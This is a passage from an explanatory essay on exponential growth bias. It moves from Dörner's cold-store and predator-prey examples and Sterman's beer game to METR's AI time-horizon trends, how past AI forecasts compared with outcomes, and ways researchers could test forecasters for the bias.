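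Andresen and Schmid therefore had 80 people control two systems in succession, first a palm house (a heated greenhouse for palms) and then the cold store. The two systems had different target temperatures and starting values but ran on the same program. Half the participants had a graph for the palm house and half had one for the cold store, so that some had a graph for both, some for only the first, some for only the second, and some for neither.

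Comparing people who had the same display in the cold store but different displays in the palm house can help show whether a graph teaches a strategy or only relieves memory. If it teaches a strategy, people who had a graph in the palm house should control the cold store better even after the graph is gone, whereas the benefit of a memory aid should disappear with it. The study's abstract explains this design but gives no results, so it doesn't establish whether or why graphs help people control delayed systems.

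### The beer game

The management researcher John Sterman studied a similar problem in a business setting, using the beer distribution game, in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). Players run the stages of a supply chain, from the factory to the retailer. They order beer from the stage before them, and it arrives after a delay. In Sterman's model, as Holt and Osman explain it, players start from the sales they expect and adjust the order for the stock they have, but they neglect the delay. A player who is short of beer therefore orders more while earlier orders are still on the way, and ends up with too much. The model closely matches how people play, including the swings between shortage and surplus. Unlike COLDSTORE, the game also makes each player depend on the others' orders, so one player's oversteering can cause trouble for another.

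### Populations that reverse direction

Dörner's chapter on time ends with two sections about animals, "Räuber und Beute" ("Predator and prey") and "Die Schmetterlinge von Kuera" ("The butterflies of Kuera"). Both concern populations whose growth or decline reverses, which people do not expect when they go by the recent trend.

A small model shows why this is difficult. It is an illustration and does not use Dörner's own equations. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

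N(t+1) = N(t)[1 + 0.4(1 − P(t)/100)]

P(t+1) = P(t)[1 + 0.4(N(t)/1,000 − 1)]

The prey increase as long as there are fewer than 100 predators, and the predators increase as long as there are more than 1,000 prey. Starting with 1,000 prey and 50 predators, the model gives these numbers from year 3 on:

| Year | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,705 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,954 | 81 |
| 5 | 2,099 | 112 |
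| 6 | 1,994 | 162 |
| 7 | 1,500 | 226 |
| 8 | 742 | 272 |
| 9 | 233 | 244 |
| 10 | 99 | 169 |
| 11 | 72 | 108 |

By year 7, the number of predators has grown by about 40% a year for three years. A forecaster who adds the latest increase every year expects 482 predators in year 11. A forecaster who has learned about exponential growth and assumes continued growth of 40% expects about 870. The correct number is 108, so the more sophisticated forecast is further off. The predator figures show little sign of the coming decline, but the prey have been declining since year 5. Predators keep increasing for a while because they still have enough to eat, much as cooling continues to arrive in a store that is already cold enough.

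Controlling such a population is no easier than predicting it. If the predators are a pest, an official might wait until year 8, when their number peaks, to order a cull. The next year there are fewer, and the cull seems to have worked, but the number would have fallen anyway. The official is likely to make this mistake again, since a pest attracts most attention at its peak.

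## What this means for forecasts of fast technological change

Dörner suspected that people's trouble with simulated herds and cold stores might reflect a problem with modern life more generally. He opened his Berlin lecture of January 1983 with a North American giant deer that lived about 30,000 years ago and had antlers about three metres wide. The antlers were a powerful weapon and may have helped the deer dig for food in the snow, but they also got in the way. Dörner compared this to running through the Grunewald, a forest in Berlin, with a three-metre beanpole across your chest. Wolves could easily catch the deer, even brambles could trap it, and it died out.

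The antlers stand for the human ability to think ahead. Other animals, Dörner said, learn only after something has gone well or badly. People can play an action through in their heads first, which let them reshape their surroundings as well as adapt to them. Over the previous hundred years, those surroundings had become far more connected and begun to change alarmingly fast. Quarrels between schools of Islam in Persia, which few Europeans would have cared about a century earlier, now affected property deals in Kronberg, a town near Frankfurt. Dörner asked whether people might become entangled in the world they had built, as the deer did in the brambles.

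He put this as a question, and the deer is an illustration rather than evidence. Unlike a deer, which cannot remove its antlers, a forecaster with poor intuitions about growth can use a calculator instead of relying on them.

The lecture does not mention exponential growth or progress in AI, and Dörner does not appear to have applied his later argument about growth to AI. In the later German edition of his book, the chapter on time has a section of about seven pages called "Ulanen und Sternenkrieger" ("Uhlans and star warriors"). Uhlans were cavalrymen with lances, so the heading in the table of contents suggests that the section is about military technology, but it does not show that it is about forecasting.

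### The comparison with COVID-19

In *Die Exponentialgesellschaft*, the German sociologist Deutschmann (2025) studies more than eighty exponential trends, including AI, inflation, traffic and the climate crisis. He takes his motto from the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called the inability to understand the exponential function humanity's greatest weakness.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, made the argument about AI more directly. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he published an essay on 27 September 2025 disputing the view that AI progress was stalling. He compared talk of an AI "bubble" with early reactions to COVID-19, when politicians and journalists were slow to accept what anyone could have predicted by extrapolating case numbers. He also presented results from several tests on which AI was still improving exponentially.

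The comparison with COVID-19 supports extrapolating for a few more doublings but not indefinitely, because growth of this kind is usually S-shaped, and COVID-19 did not keep growing exponentially. Epidemiologists also know why infections grow exponentially at first, since each infected person infects others, whereas AI has no equally simple mechanism. A trend that people have only observed can change when investment or research methods change.

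It is also clear what to count in an epidemic, and much less clear what to count in AI.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff estimate how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They give the tasks to an AI system and fit a curve to its chance of success at each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length at which the curve passes through 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, although the system is usually much faster.

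In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates based on 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. If that is the starting point and growth continues at the same rate, the horizon after t days is

H(t) = 320 × 2^(t/131) minutes

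The table shows the result for the central estimate and for both ends of the interval. The last row is a linear extrapolation. It adds 274 minutes each year, which is about how much the horizon rose in the year before the starting point if it followed the 131-day trend.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 107 days | 57 hours | 604 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
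| Doubling every 161 days | 26 hours | 124 hours |
| Adding 274 minutes a year | 10 hours | 14 hours |

If the trend continues, the straight-line projection will be too low by a factor of almost four after one year and almost 18 after two. Even the slowest exponential projection is far above it.

The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. An error in the starting value changes the whole projection by the same factor, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows over time. The fastest projection is 2.2 times the slowest after one year and 4.9 times after two.

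The choice of period affects the forecast more than either interval suggests. Measured from 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, which gives 19 hours after one year. Measured from 2024, it was 89 days, which gives 93 hours, but METR published no interval for the 89-day estimate. People who understand exponential growth well can therefore make one-year forecasts that differ by a factor of almost five because they extrapolate from different periods.

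METR thinks a logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, fits poorly because METR has seen no sign that growth is slowing. When a logistic curve is fitted only to early growth, small differences in the data can also produce wildly different upper limits. This is a good reason not to name a particular limit, but it doesn't show that there is none.

Checking such projections has become difficult. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the central one-year projection is more than twice that. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),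 the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's researchers found none of the tests useful.

The doubling time is easier to defend than the horizon of any particular model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks, including attempts in which they failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling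 time.

Each doubling is also probably not an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Some of the fast past growth may have come from crossing this easier range.

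The figures also apply mainly to software and similar work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives doubling times of two to six months for software and reasoning tasks, but about 20 months for self-driving. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

### How forecasts of AI turned out

If people forecast AI progress by adding the same amount each period, their forecasts should mostly be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave the lowest forecasts. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six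 to 18 months.

The table gives four forecasts for the end of 2026. FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Annualised revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year.

| What people forecast | Forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
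| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on par with the Millennium problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027.

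The forecasts were too low, as exponential growth bias would predict, but not always by as much as the bias would suggest. In July, with five months still to go, the superforecasters' revenue figure was already about a tenth too low. The typical error in the Swiss epidemic experiment was far larger. Anyone who expected $90 billion had allowed for a lot of growth. The misses are also not independent, because a period of fast AI progress would raise revenue, test scores and time horizons together.

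Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) even shows the opposite pattern. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed because their dates were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the most publicized predictions, and bold ones attract the most attention. Todd's comparison is better evidence of what forecasters generally expected, because it includes panels in which many people answered the same questions. In both sources,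 well-known AI leaders tend to name dates that are too early.

### Other reasons for forecasting too little

Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. One is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. He misjudged which growth rate to use, but someone can expect a fast period to end without misunderstanding exponential growth.

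Todd's other mistake is much closer to the one Dörner describes. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two is assuming linear growth. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts then became more accurate. Because he corrected them together, the improvement does not show how much each had contributed to his earlier errors.

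Test scores are an awkward place to look for the bias because they stop at 100%. A score of 40% can double only once. Converting a score p into odds, p/(1 − p), removes the upper limit. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, as does going from 80% to 90%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, which raised the odds from 0.67 to 15.7, more than four doublings in about nine months. A straight line through the percentages would have missed this growth, but an exponential curve would soon have predicted a score above 100%.

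Other forecasters doubted that AI could do a particular kind of work at all. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He changed his mind partly because they had started to solve important open problems in mathematics. Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Both were mistaken about what AI could do, and understanding doubling times better would not have corrected them.

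The rate of growth can also increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discuss METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This surprised even Lifland and his colleagues, who are known for expecting very fast progress. A forecaster who continued the old exponential trend would predict too little progress here, even with correct arithmetic. Longer forecasts are also sensitive to acceleration. Writing for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon study points out that in one well-known model, the assumption about how growth accelerates can move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

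The same AI progress can look steady on one measure and exponential on another. On a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models, progress looks like a shallow straight line. But if each additional point multiplies the time horizon by 1.1, a rise of seven points every few months roughly doubles the horizon each time. It would then be correct to extend the index in a straight line, but not the time horizon.

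The strongest challenge to exponential forecasts comes from data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with these data. At 80% reliability, the time horizons Naam derives from test scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in real work and 41 times as long as those Google found. For the best models on 1 September 2026, test scores imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to tests that favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer.

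How much this matters depends on whether the gap is constant. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 33 takes about 22 months to make up, so real work would follow the tests with a lag of less than two years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and at that rate the lag would keep growing. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and the 26.7 hours come from converting ECI scores rather than from METR's own tests. Still, a low forecast for AI in everyday work may have been more accurate than an extrapolation of METR's trend.

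### How to recognise the bias in forecasts

Exponential growth bias should make forecasts fall further behind as the forecast period gets longer, but an outdated growth rate also produces widening errors. If someone expects the time horizon to double every 196 days when it really doubles every 131, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year and 3.6 after two. Linear extrapolation is too low by factors of 3.7 and 17.6, but a very cautious estimate of the growth rate could produce errors just as large.

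A better test would change how forecasters see the trend without changing the facts. Researchers could give everyone the same past time horizons, then randomly assign some people to also see the doubling time, or to first estimate the values for several intermediate dates. Both methods raised estimates in the COVID-19 studies. If they also raised forecasts of AI, an expected slowdown could not explain the difference, since forecasters in every group would have the same reasons to expect one. Researchers would still have to wait for the outcome to learn whether the higher forecasts were more accurate.

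Another test could be run before the outcome is known. The Swiss students were much better at estimating days than case numbers. Researchers could ask AI forecasters both when the time horizon will reach 40 hours and how long it will be on a given date. Someone who expects 40 hours by December 2027, but also gives 15 hours as the most likely horizon for that month, has contradicted themselves. A belief that AI will soon slow down would lead to a later date and a shorter horizon, but it would not make the two answers contradict each other.
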